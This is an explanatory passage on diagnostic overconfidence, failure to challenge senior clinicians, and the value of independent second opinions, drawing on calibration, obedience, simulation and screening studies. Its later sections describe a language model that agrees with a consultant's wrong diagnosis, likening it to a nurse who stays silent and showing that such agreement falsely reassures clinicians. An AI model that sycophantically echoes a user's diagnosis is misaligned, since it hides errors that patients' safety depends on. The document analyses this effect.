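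Researchers use both measures, and sometimes a correlation between confidence and accuracy instead, so "poorly calibrated" can mean several things. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration. It found little evidence that clinicians' confidence tracks their accuracy. Some studies reported overconfidence and others underconfidence.

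### Easier and harder cases

In 2013 the cognitive psychologist Ashley Meyer, the patient safety researcher Hardeep Singh and their colleagues asked 118 American general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's medical institutions, describes one of each. The easier case was a 60-year-old man with three weeks of cramping abdominal pain, weight loss, anaemia and hidden blood in his stool, a combination that should make a doctor think of bowel cancer. The harder case was a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, aching joints and painful shoulders, but no swelling.

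The internists saw each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. After each stage they gave up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive test, they also chose what other help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or something to read.

| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
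|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell sharply on the harder cases, but confidence fell by less than one point. Internists who felt more confident requested fewer additional tests. Internists asked for reference material more often on the harder cases, so they probably noticed some difficulty, but Singh told CRICO that they did not seek tests or advice when they most needed them.

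A rating of 6.4 out of 10 does not necessarily mean that a doctor sees a 64 per cent chance of being right. The choice of cases also affects how overconfident doctors appear. Suppose that six in ten patients who look like the man with the painful shoulders have the disease most doctors would think of first. A doctor who gives that diagnosis with a confidence of 6 out of 10 is perfectly calibrated across all such patients, but will look very overconfident if researchers pick only those who don't have the disease. The study is therefore better evidence that doctors can't tell which cases they will get wrong than that they overrate themselves this much in everyday practice.

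For *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 cases of acute headache, none caused by an injury, to resemble ordinary practice. They asked 52 doctors in France whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half the patients did, because they had at least one "red flag", such as a stiff neck. Typically, about 87 per cent of the doctors judged a case correctly when it had no red flags or at least two, but only 58 per cent did when it had one. The doctors' average confidence did not differ significantly with the number of red flags.

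### Students, residents and faculty

In *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) compared 72 final-year medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 internists on the faculty of three medical centres. They wrote detailed summaries of 36 difficult cases, gave nine to each participant, and counted an answer as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on the participant's list. To measure confidence, they asked participants how likely they would be to seek help with the case, and counted those who would not as confident.

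The table's first two rows come from *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005), except for the students' accuracy, which is calculated from the overall figure of 40 per cent. The other two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| Share of all cases | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confidence matched correctness | 78% | 63% | 64% |
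| Wrong but confident | 6% | 15% | 13% |
| Right but unsure | 17% | 22% | 23% |

The students' confidence matched their correctness most often, but mainly because the cases were too hard for them and they knew it. Faculty were right more often than residents but weren't noticeably better at knowing when they were right. All three groups were underconfident more often than overconfident, which doesn't fit well with the idea that doctors are generally too sure of themselves. However, the case summaries often left out decisive results such as biopsies, so even a doctor with the right diagnosis had good reason to want help.

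### What autopsies found

Written cases come with a known answer, but for real patients an autopsy is often the best available check. In *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?* (2001), Podbregar, Voga and Krivec reviewed the records of 126 patients who had died in an intensive care unit, rated how certain each diagnosis had been before death, and compared that diagnosis with the autopsy findings. Their conference abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), gives the full breakdown.

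| Certainty before death | Autopsy confirmed the diagnosis | New diagnosis, treatment probably the same | New diagnosis, treatment probably different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 31.0% | 8.7% |
| Minor doubt | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Major doubt | 34.2% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

*Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Berner and Graber, 2008), an influential review, cites this study as showing that completely certain doctors were wrong 40 per cent of the time. That is true only if "wrong" includes missing any relevant condition. In most of those patients, knowing about the missed condition probably would not have changed the treatment. The last column is more worrying, because errors that might have led to a death were almost as common when doctors were certain as when they had serious doubts. But it contains only 12 patients, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

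Podbregar and colleagues conclude that no level of certainty predicted what the autopsy would find. This seems too strong, because the autopsy confirmed the diagnosis much more often when doctors were certain. They report no significant difference between the groups, but a standard test on the confirmed diagnoses alone gives a p-value of about 0.03. The study also leaves out all patients who were saved by doctors who were certain and correct, and fewer than half of the patients who died had an autopsy.

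### Are doctors overconfident in general?

The French doctors were overconfident, with an average confidence of 87.5 per cent and an average accuracy of 78.6 per cent. Of the 52 doctors, 46 were more confident than accurate. They were typically about four points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, much like the invented doctor in the first table. When they wrongly judged an urgent headache to be safe, their confidence still averaged 84 per cent. The more accurate doctors were no more confident than the others, so a colleague could not have used confidence to work out whose judgment to trust.

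Confidence can be a better guide to accuracy in other settings. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a 2025 study of possible melanomas on the face, clinicians who felt mildly or very confident were right 78.1 per cent of the time in the easiest of three tests, compared with 71.2 per cent for all clinicians. Doctors also aren't always very confident. In *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims*, general practitioners and trainees were only about 55 per cent confident in their leading diagnosis, and their accuracy scores were lower still, between 0.39 and 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

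The result also depends on how researchers ask. Cassam describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that overconfidence disappears when people estimate how many of their answers were right, instead of rating each one. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that their doctors underestimated their total score by about ten points on average. However, they also report a median estimate of 83.3 per cent, which is higher than the doctors' actual accuracy and hard to reconcile with an average underestimate. In any case, a doctor can know that she misjudges one headache in five and still feel nearly certain about the patient in front of her, and that near certainty decides whether she orders a scan.

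Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimating one's own performance from believing oneself better than other people. Calibration studies measure the first, so these results don't show that doctors are arrogant. A doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis may well think that any colleague would have reached it.

### Why would a doctor be too sure?

Berner and Graber argue that overconfidence is a major cause of diagnostic error, and link it to complacency and to doctors' tendency to disregard guidelines and decision support. Later authors have offered several mutually compatible explanations for overconfidence.

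One explanation for doctors' overconfidence is that they seldom find out about their mistakes. Ashley Meyer contrasts them with weather forecasters, who get constant feedback and can adjust. If an emergency doctor misses a breathless woman's clot and the ward team finds it two days later, the emergency doctor may never hear of it. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that clinicians who hear nothing carry on as if they had been right, which would explain why missing feedback raises confidence instead of just making it erratic. They also cite experiments in which feedback during training improved calibration. Meyer and Singh (2019), in *How should physicians hear back about their diagnostic errors*, want health systems to provide feedback routinely, but leave open which outcomes to track and who would tell doctors who have no supervisor.

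Another explanation is that people feel sure when the facts they have make a coherent story, whether or not those facts prove much. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw this when assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. As Cassam recounts, the assessors learned that their predictions were little better than guesses, but still felt confident about each new candidate. Experiments reviewed by Aiyer and colleagues fit this explanation. Clinicians became more confident when they received extra information with no diagnostic value, and stayed fairly confident when a false history led them to the wrong diagnosis. The breathless woman's weak heart, earlier admissions and high hormone level also make a coherent story, but all of them are compatible with a clot.

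Professional norms may also play a part. Cassam quotes Croskerry and Norman, who usually take opposite sides in the debate about bias. In 2008 they wrote together that in medicine "confidence is valued over uncertainty". Patients want a doctor who seems to know what is wrong, and colleagues listen more to people who sound sure. These norms better explain why doctors express confidence than why they feel it. Doctors in the online experiments had no patient to reassure, so norms can explain those results only if doctors have come to feel the confidence they show.

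### Help that waits for the doctor to ask

Decision support software gives clinicians diagnoses, warnings or recommendations about a patient, either on request or unprompted. Charles Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that always waiting for a request is "suboptimal", and his study's figures support this. Out of 100 cases, the faculty internists would have got 50 wrong. They would have sought help with 37 of those, and with another 23 that they had got right. Software that responded only to requests would have had no chance to catch the remaining 13 errors, about a quarter of the total.

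Running the tool on every case would have meant 40 more consultations, and would have caught those 13 only if its advice was good and the internists accepted it. That seems worthwhile when a third of the confident diagnoses are wrong, but Friedman and colleagues chose difficult cases. In ordinary practice far more of the confident diagnoses would be right, and doctors might soon tire of the interruptions. Friedman also warned that an unsure doctor who asks for advice may abandon a correct diagnosis.

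In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a 2021 experiment, residents were even worse at seeking help where they needed it. They wanted to consult additional resources in 68 per cent of the cases they got wrong and 59 per cent of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found the cases they got wrong more complex, so they had some sense of difficulty but barely acted on it. Confidence does not always keep doctors from involving others, however. Aiyer and colleagues cite one study in which more confident doctors referred more patients to specialists.

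Cassam doubts that teaching doctors about overconfidence would solve the problem, because overconfident people are unlikely to look for the fault in themselves. He prefers safeguards that don't depend on self-knowledge, like a car designed so that drivers can't lock their keys inside. For the breathless woman, that might be a program that checks the chart and prompts the doctor to consider a clot whenever a patient has breathlessness, one swollen calf and clear lungs. The prompt would appear even if her doctor was sure she had heart failure and didn't think to consult the program, but only if someone had recorded the swollen calf.

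### Confidence after a computer's advice

Advice can change a doctor's confidence without changing the diagnosis. Suppose a program agrees with all 100 of the invented doctor's diagnoses, and she becomes five points surer of each one she was not already certain about. She is still right 70 per cent of the time, but her average confidence rises from 83 to 87 per cent, so her overconfidence grows from 13 points to 17. A study that measured only accuracy would find that the program had done nothing. (*Does an agreeable model make a clinician's error worse?* examines whether agreement has this effect.)

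Studies of older decision support disagree about whether it raises or lowers clinicians' confidence. Aiyer and colleagues describe four. In one, clinicians were no more confident when they adopted the computer's recommendation, and in another, both confidence and accuracy rose. In the other two, clinicians were less confident in decisions that used the computer's recommendations. This may be because they used the computer mainly for cases they already found difficult, rather than because its advice caused doubt.

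Kourtidis and colleagues studied 248 family physicians, about a tenth of them not yet fully qualified, and gave some of them diagnostic suggestions at the start of a case. Those who received suggestions were slightly less certain of their final diagnosis (an average of 6.73 versus 7.06), even though they changed their initial diagnosis a little less often (15 per cent of the time versus 19). Suggestions that bring alternatives to mind may make a doctor less sure even if she keeps her first answer. An AI model that simply agrees with her diagnosis doesn't give her that reason to doubt it.

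The wording of the advice may also matter. Lange, a researcher, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that disagreeing with a fluent system takes a lot of mental effort, especially on a busy shift. He and his colleagues have proposed a framework called BODHI to help models use uncertainty, and he thinks the system should show how uncertain its answers are instead of leaving clinicians to second-guess them. But a confidence rating of 90 per cent helps the doctor only if about nine in ten of the answers given that rating are right.

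## Why do people in clinical teams fail to challenge a wrong diagnosis?

On the ward that evening, a nurse helps the breathless woman into bed and sees that one of her calves is larger than the other. The consultant, the senior doctor in charge, has just told the team that her heart failure is back. The nurse says nothing, and the team goes on treating heart failure.

A nurse who sees a patient's swollen calf may say nothing because they don't know it can point to a clot, assume the consultant has already seen it, or expect a sharp reply. An authority gradient, a difference in status that makes it hard for a junior person to challenge a senior one, could explain the last two reasons but not the first. People can also mislead each other by keeping quiet. *Speaking up* (Srivastava, 2013) describes two doctors who discovered after a patient's death that both had doubted he was fit for surgery.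 Neither had spoken, so each could have taken the other's silence for agreement.

### Trusting a colleague and fearing one

The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), distinguish two ways in which other people influence our judgments. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", as when a nurse decides that the consultant probably knows better. Normative influence is pressure to do what others expect, as when a nurse thinks the consultant is wrong but keeps quiet to avoid annoying him. The two usually occur together, but normative influence can change what people say without changing what they believe.

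Deutsch and Gerard adapted an experiment by Solomon Asch in which a student matches the length of a line after several people working for the experimenter have given an obviously wrong answer. Each student had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer. Some sat with the others and answered aloud. The rest sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices.

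| Situation | Average number of wrong answers copied |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, in a team competing for a prize | 12.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on an erasable pad | 3.9 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on paper | 1.4 |

Asch's students made less than one error on average when they worked alone, so even the anonymous students copied the others a lot. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that these students took the others' answers as evidence. But some had not realised that nobody could identify them, so they may have felt some social pressure too.

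The students copied twice as many wrong answers when they belonged to a team, although the prize of theatre tickets went to the teams with the fewest errors. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the others. They may also have trusted their teammates more because everyone now had a reason to be careful. Either way, a strong team spirit on a ward won't necessarily make a nurse more willing to disagree. Writing an answer down first helped a lot, which suggests that the nurse would find it easier to mention the calf after recording it in the chart.

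### An order that nurses should have refused

The best-known study of obedience in hospitals is Charles Hofling's experiment, described in Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg, the hospital did not allow orders by telephone, and none of the nurses had met Dr Smith. All but one set out to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

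In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed the overdose, and the others said they had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. This seems more like inattention and informational influence than fear, though the nurses also said that doctors became annoyed when anyone refused a telephone order. The study can't separate these causes because Hofling put every nurse in the same situation. The comparison with the 33 is also weak because most of them were students, they worked at a different hospital, and nobody was waiting on the telephone for their answer.

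In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for too much Valium, and only two got ready to give it. Unlike the nurses in the earlier study, where 21 out of 22 obeyed, these nurses knew the drug, recognised the doctor's name and could consult colleagues. Any of those differences might explain why so few obeyed, but the earlier result does not describe nurses in general.

### Wrong instructions in simulations

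More recent studies stage a dangerous mistake with mannequins and actors and record who objects. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered trainee anaesthetists to give blood to a patient who, for religious reasons, had refused transfusions under any circumstances. Most complied, and most did not question the order, even when the team was informal and friendly.

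In debriefings and interviews, all but one of the trainees said they had known not to give the blood, and the exception had misheard the details. These accounts suggest that the trainees did not find the case ambiguous, as some readers had wondered. They may have sounded surer afterwards than they felt at the time, but this is the clearest evidence here that people will act against their own judgment because a senior tells them to.

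*Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017) describes 48 teams who were treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat when an actor playing a senior doctor came in and ordered the wrong dose of a drug, to be given in the wrong way. Half the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when they challenged it weakly and when the actor was more domineering, and the rate also varied between hospitals. The researchers did not randomly assign the actor's manner, so it may not have caused the difference.

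Seniority doesn't always silence people. Simply Psychology describes an experiment by Violato and colleagues in which 38 of 59 students directly challenged an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Burtscher (2020) found that hierarchy had no significant effect on how often nurses spoke up in 39 simulated acute care teams.

A wrong diagnosis is usually harder to recognise than a dose above the limit on a label. In *The effects of rudeness, experience, and perspective-taking on challenging premature closure* (2020), doctors in a children's intensive care unit took over the care of a simulated patient, a 14-year-old girl with leukaemia. A colleague told them she had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but fluid around her heart was stopping it from filling. The diagnosis was challenged by 31 per cent of residents, compared with 86 per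 cent of fellows, who are further along in training, and 82 per cent of fully trained specialists.

An authority gradient could explain these figures, but a gap in knowledge could explain them equally well, since a resident who never thinks of fluid around the heart has no alternative diagnosis to suggest. The researchers also had the colleague deliver some of the handoffs rudely. Doctors challenged the diagnosis in 55 per cent of simulations after a rude handoff and 71 per cent after a neutral one. With only 41 simulations, that difference could easily be due to chance.

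### What people say stopped them

Fear is only one of the reasons clinicians give for keeping quiet. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a survey of medical and nursing students in Ibero-American countries, found that about four in ten of the more experienced students had stayed silent about a risk to a patient. The most common barrier was fear of a bad reaction from professionals or mentors, followed by doubt about how best to speak up. But in *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, a survey of rehabilitation staff, the most common barrier was the belief that speaking up would be ineffective, which 38 per cent mentioned, while 25 per cent mentioned the other person's unpredictable reaction.

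Some people stay silent because they expect to be ignored. Deutsch and Gerard's distinction doesn't cover this reason, since someone can expect to be ignored without trusting the senior's judgment or fearing the senior's anger. The review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* does cover it, because it considers both whether people think speaking up is safe and whether they think it will work.

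Managers interviewed for *The ideal-reality gap* thought that nurses often stay silent because they haven't recognised the hazard. They also said that some nurses avoid raising a problem because they expect to have to solve it themselves. But managers may find it easier to blame a nurse's lack of knowledge than the way the ward treats people who object.

People may not fully understand why they stay silent. The Human Diver's blog post *Authority gradient* quotes a simulation study in which researchers asked participants why they had not challenged a senior doctor. Thirty-seven per cent had no answer, and only 12 per cent cited the doctor's authority. In 35 per cent of situations, participants had noticed that the plan conflicted with what they knew but had decided not to say so.

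### Teaching people to object

Training often gives people a script for challenging a senior. In one common version, the junior says what they have noticed and why it worries them, then asks for the senior's view. The nurse might say, "Her left calf is much bigger than her right, and I'm worried about a clot. What do you make of it?" This raises the problem without accusing the consultant of a mistake.

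*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* reports a randomised trial of this kind of training with 71 practising anaesthetists in Boston. Thirty-five took a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation, and the other 36 took it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object. The workshop made no significant difference to how they responded to any of the three. The obstacle they mentioned most often was uncertainty about the issue, and teaching people how to phrase an objection does little to resolve that. Having a second opinion was one of the things that helped.

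Other training has had better results. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that trainee anaesthetists who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than trainees who had only general teamwork training. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that an earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues also found an improvement, but participants in that study knew they would get opportunities to practise speaking up. Nurses on a ward don't know in advance when they will need to challenge a consultant.

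Senior staff can also tell people that they want to hear objections. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe two attempts to do this with videos. In one, nurses watched senior staff ask them to speak up, then made plans for doing so. They later reported on a questionnaire that they spoke up more, while a comparison group did not change. In the other, interns watched senior doctors recall their own difficulties as juniors, but researchers who observed the interns' behaviour found no significant improvement. The programmes differed in other ways, but questionnaire answers may be easier to improve than behaviour, given that nearly all of Hofling's 33 respondents said they would refuse the order.

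The friendly team in the blood transfusion experiment did not get most trainees to object, but being friendly is different from asking for objections. O'Donovan and McAuliffe found mixed results across 14 programmes and doubt that education alone can change such deep-rooted habits. *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, a review of 34 studies, concludes that no single approach suits every setting.

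### Does speaking up protect patients?

A junior can object without changing the decision, which would still count as a success in a study that measured only whether juniors spoke up. MDDUS's *Axing the totem pole* describes a doctor who feared that a child with chickenpox was developing a life-threatening complication. He raised this with a senior doctor, who told him to send the child home, and the child died that night.

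The evidence that speaking up improves care is mostly indirect. ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012) reports that, among 31 anaesthesia teams, those that used speaking-up techniques also performed better technically. But the teams were working in a simulation, and more skilful staff may both perform better and find it easier to object. O'Donovan and McAuliffe cite one course after which near misses and serious events requiring investigation fell markedly, though something else at the hospital could have caused the fall.

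*Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of psychological safety, the belief that people can be candid at work without suffering for it. Five found a significant link with some measure of patient safety, but the measures ranged from reported errors to the use of restraints on psychiatric wards. Counts of reported errors are hard to interpret because staff who feel free to speak may report more of them. In one study, units with less psychological safety restrained patients more but secluded them less. Montgomery and colleagues draw no clear conclusion about whether psychological safety makes patients safer. The better evidence on training staff to challenge a senior comes from how they behave in simulations, but it is also inconsistent.

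### A silent nurse and an agreeable model

A language model that agrees with the consultant about heart failure, when it would have ranked a clot first from the findings alone, resembles the nurse who stayed silent. In both cases, the consultant misses a diagnosis that the nurse or the model could have suggested.

The causes are different. The nurse may fear a reprimand or a bad working relationship. A model has no job to lose, but training on people's preferences resembles normative influence, because it rewards meeting their expectations. A model may also have learned that doctors' diagnoses are usually right, which is closer to informational influence. (*Why do language models accept a diagnosis suggested to them?* covers experiments that vary whose opinion the model sees.)

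The trainees who gave the blood could say afterwards that they had known it was wrong. A model writes its reply with the consultant's opinion already in its input, so the opinion may change the diagnosis the model reaches as well as the one it states. Questioning the model may therefore not reveal a correct answer, because it may never have reached one. This is an inference, since none of these experiments with clinicians involved a model. People may change their judgment too, as Hofling's nurses who assumed the dose was safe apparently did, rather than just staying silent.

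The model's agreement would probably also reassure the consultant more than the nurse's silence, because the agreement is explicit and likely to come with reasons. These experiments did not test this.

The nurse and the model may also need different remedies. If the consultant convinces the nurse that objecting is safe, the nurse can say what they already think. A model has no fear that reassurance could remove, so asking it the question without mentioning heart failure would probably do more good.

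## When is a second opinion worth having?

If the consultant shows a colleague the breathless woman's findings without mentioning heart failure, the colleague may still say "heart failure". That answer is evidence for the diagnosis because it could have been different. How strong the evidence is depends on how accurate the colleague is and whether the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three readers and a majority vote

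In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority vote is to be right. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, and assumes that the voters are equally accurate and make errors independently. If each voter is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

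Suppose three doctors independently check the same scans for a clot, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right on 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 per cent, of the scans. Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1 per cent. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, and a majority of five doctors is right 83.7 per cent of the time. But if the scans are so misleading that each doctor is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three does worse than a single doctor, at 35.2 per cent.

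The gain depends on the doctors making independent errors. If the second and third doctors copy the first on half the scans and judge the rest for themselves, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time on the copied scans and 78.4 per cent on the others, or 74.2 per cent overall. If they always copy the first, the vote is no more accurate than one doctor.

Doctors can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. They learn from similar textbooks, find the same cases hard, and may rely on the same chart that omits the fact that only one calf is swollen. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, measured the effect of such shared errors. Participants without AI help were right 67.8 per cent of the time on average. Majority votes by committees of three, assembled from these individual answers, were right 70.5 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent,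 the jury theorem gives a figure of 75.6 per cent. The committees got only about a third of the possible gain, as if two members had copied the third in roughly two cases out of three.

### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and models

Most diagnoses involve more than two possible answers. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students submit ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The participants didn't discuss the cases; the researchers merged their lists afterwards, giving less weight to lower-ranked diagnoses. They counted a merged list as correct if its top three included the right answer.

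Individuals were right 62.5 per cent of the time, groups of two about 75 per cent, and groups of nine 85.6 per cent. Two doctors from outside the relevant specialty (77.7 per cent) did better than one specialist (66.3 per cent). The scoring helped the groups somewhat, because a merged list usually has three chances of being right, while a person who names only one diagnosis has one. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points when each person contributed one diagnosis and only the top answer counted.

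These gains are much larger than those of the cancer committees, probably because wrong answers are spread out when a question has many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. If four of nine doctors correctly say "pulmonary embolism" and the other five each suggest something different, the right diagnosis gets the most votes even though most of the group missed it.

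But a group doesn't always beat its best member. Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study in which Ralf Kurvers and colleagues pooled more than 20,000 judgments that over 140 doctors had made about breast and skin cancer. They used either a majority vote or the most confident doctor's answer. The groups beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. In a majority vote, two less accurate doctors can outvote a better one. If one doctor is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time, so a patient who knew which doctor was best should ignore the other two.

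Patients and hospitals often don't know which doctor is best, and 79.2 per cent is still better than the 70 per cent they would get by choosing one of the three at random. Pooling also makes the choice of doctor matter less. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021) found in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* that pooling reduced differences in accuracy between decision makers in cancer diagnosis, fingerprint analysis and forecasting.

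Such a group can include a language model. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five models 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project and merged their answers with those of doctors. One doctor combined with one model was more accurate than either alone. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little. This is consistent with Kurvers's result, because Zöller and colleagues gave more weight to more accurate sources instead of counting every vote equally.

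The combination worked because doctors and models often missed different diagnoses. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, a single doctor included it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When a doctor left it off, a model included it in 31 to 51 per cent. Models agreed with each other more than they agreed with doctors, especially when they were wrong, so a second model adds less variety than a doctor does.

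The doctors' and models' errors still overlapped. Individual doctors left out the right diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases and the best model in 34 per cent. If these omissions had been independent, both would have left it out in about 17 per cent of cases, but the published figures imply about 24 per cent. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are well out of date. More accurate models gained less from adding a doctor, so doctors may add less to today's models.

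The models in this study saw the cases but not the doctors' answers, so they had no doctor's opinion to agree with. The benefit might have been much smaller if each doctor had first told the model their diagnosis.

### How much should agreement reassure a doctor?

A second reader's agreement should make a doctor surer of her diagnosis if the reader agrees more often when the diagnosis is right than when it is wrong. The ratio of these two rates is the likelihood ratio of agreement. Multiplying the doctor's initial odds of being right by this ratio gives her odds after the second reader agrees.

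A hypothetical doctor is right 70 per cent of the time, so the odds that any one of her diagnoses is right are 7:3. An independent reader agrees with 80 per cent of her right diagnoses and 10 per cent of her wrong ones. An agreeable reader agrees with 98 per cent of the right ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The table covers 1,000 of her diagnoses, 700 right and 300 wrong.

| | Independent reader | Agreeable reader |
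|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses: agrees | 560 | 686 |
| Right diagnoses: disagrees | 140 | 14 |
| Wrong diagnoses: agrees | 30 | 270 |
| Wrong diagnoses: disagrees | 270 | 30 |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 8 | 1.09 |
| Chance that she is right, once the reader agrees | 95% | 72% |
| Share of her errors that the reader flags | 90% | 10% |

Agreement from the independent reader raises the odds that the diagnosis is right from 7:3 to 56:3, but agreement from the agreeable reader barely changes them, because that reader would probably have agreed even if the diagnosis were wrong. A doctor who found the agreeable reader's agreement as reassuring as the independent reader's would be 95 per cent sure of diagnoses that are right 72 per cent of the time.

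The independent reader is harder to work with. It disputes 410 diagnoses, including 140 that were correct, so the doctor has to spend time on false alarms and may sometimes give up a correct diagnosis. The agreeable reader disputes only 44. A hospital that judged the two by how often they agreed with its doctors would choose the agreeable reader, which agrees 96 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the independent one.

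When the agreeable reader does object, though, the doctor should take it just as seriously. She is wrong in 30 of the 44 cases it disputes (68 per cent), compared with 270 of the 410 that the independent reader disputes (66 per cent). The agreeable reader's weakness is the 270 errors it lets through. (*Does an agreeable model make a clinician's error worse?* gives agreement rates that researchers have measured for language models.)

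A colleague who judges separately but shares some of her blind spots falls between the two. If the colleague agrees with 80 per cent of her right diagnoses and 40 per cent of her wrong ones, agreement is twice as likely when she is right, and it raises her chance of being right from 70 to 82 per cent.

The same calculation shows how much extra weight a repeated entry in the breathless woman's chart should get. Counting the ambulance crew's guess once left heart failure and a clot equally likely. Suppose that, after reading the crew's report, the emergency doctor would write "heart failure" for 95 per cent of patients like her who have it and for 80 per cent of those who have a clot. The doctor's entry then multiplies the odds of heart failure by about 1.2, which lowers the probability of a clot from 50 to 46 per cent. The entry should probably count for more if the doctor reached the diagnosis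 without knowing the crew's opinion.

### Hiding the first reader's decision

Breast cancer screening provides a large real-world test of whether second readers copy the first. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some second readers can see the first reader's decision, and others are "blinded" to it. Blinded second readers find some cancers that first readers miss. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 Dutch mammograms. First readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer.

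*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded reading for 1,119,191 women in England. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her in an estimated 74.7 per cent of cases if they could see that decision, and 69.8 per cent if they could not. When the first reader did not recall her, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

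When two readers disagree about a mammogram, English breast screening centres send the case to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. If the second reader simply copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, there is no disagreement and the case skips this check. Centres recalled 4.16 per cent of women when the second reader could see the first decision and 3.96 per cent when they could not, but found cancer at about the same rate. Of the women recalled after unblinded reading, 20.6 per cent had cancer, compared with 22.1 per cent after blinded reading.

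Blinding may not explain all of that difference. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though first readers have no earlier decision to copy. Centres that use blinding may have more experienced staff or different patients, but this explanation is less likely because blinding was also associated with fewer recalls at six centres that used both methods.

A Dutch study had a stronger design, because the screening programme switched between the two methods every month. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014) followed 87,487 screenings for two years. Blinded reading caught 83 per cent of the cancers and unblinded reading 76 per cent. Blinded reading also led to more false alarms, with 2.6 per cent of women recalled unnecessarily, compared with 2.2 per cent under unblinded reading.

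So blinding led to more recalls in the Netherlands but was associated with fewer in England, probably because the two programmes handled disagreements differently. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, so extra disagreements led to both more detected cancers and more false alarms. In England, arbitration could filter out some of the false alarms. Independent reading is therefore more useful when someone has time to review the disputed cases.

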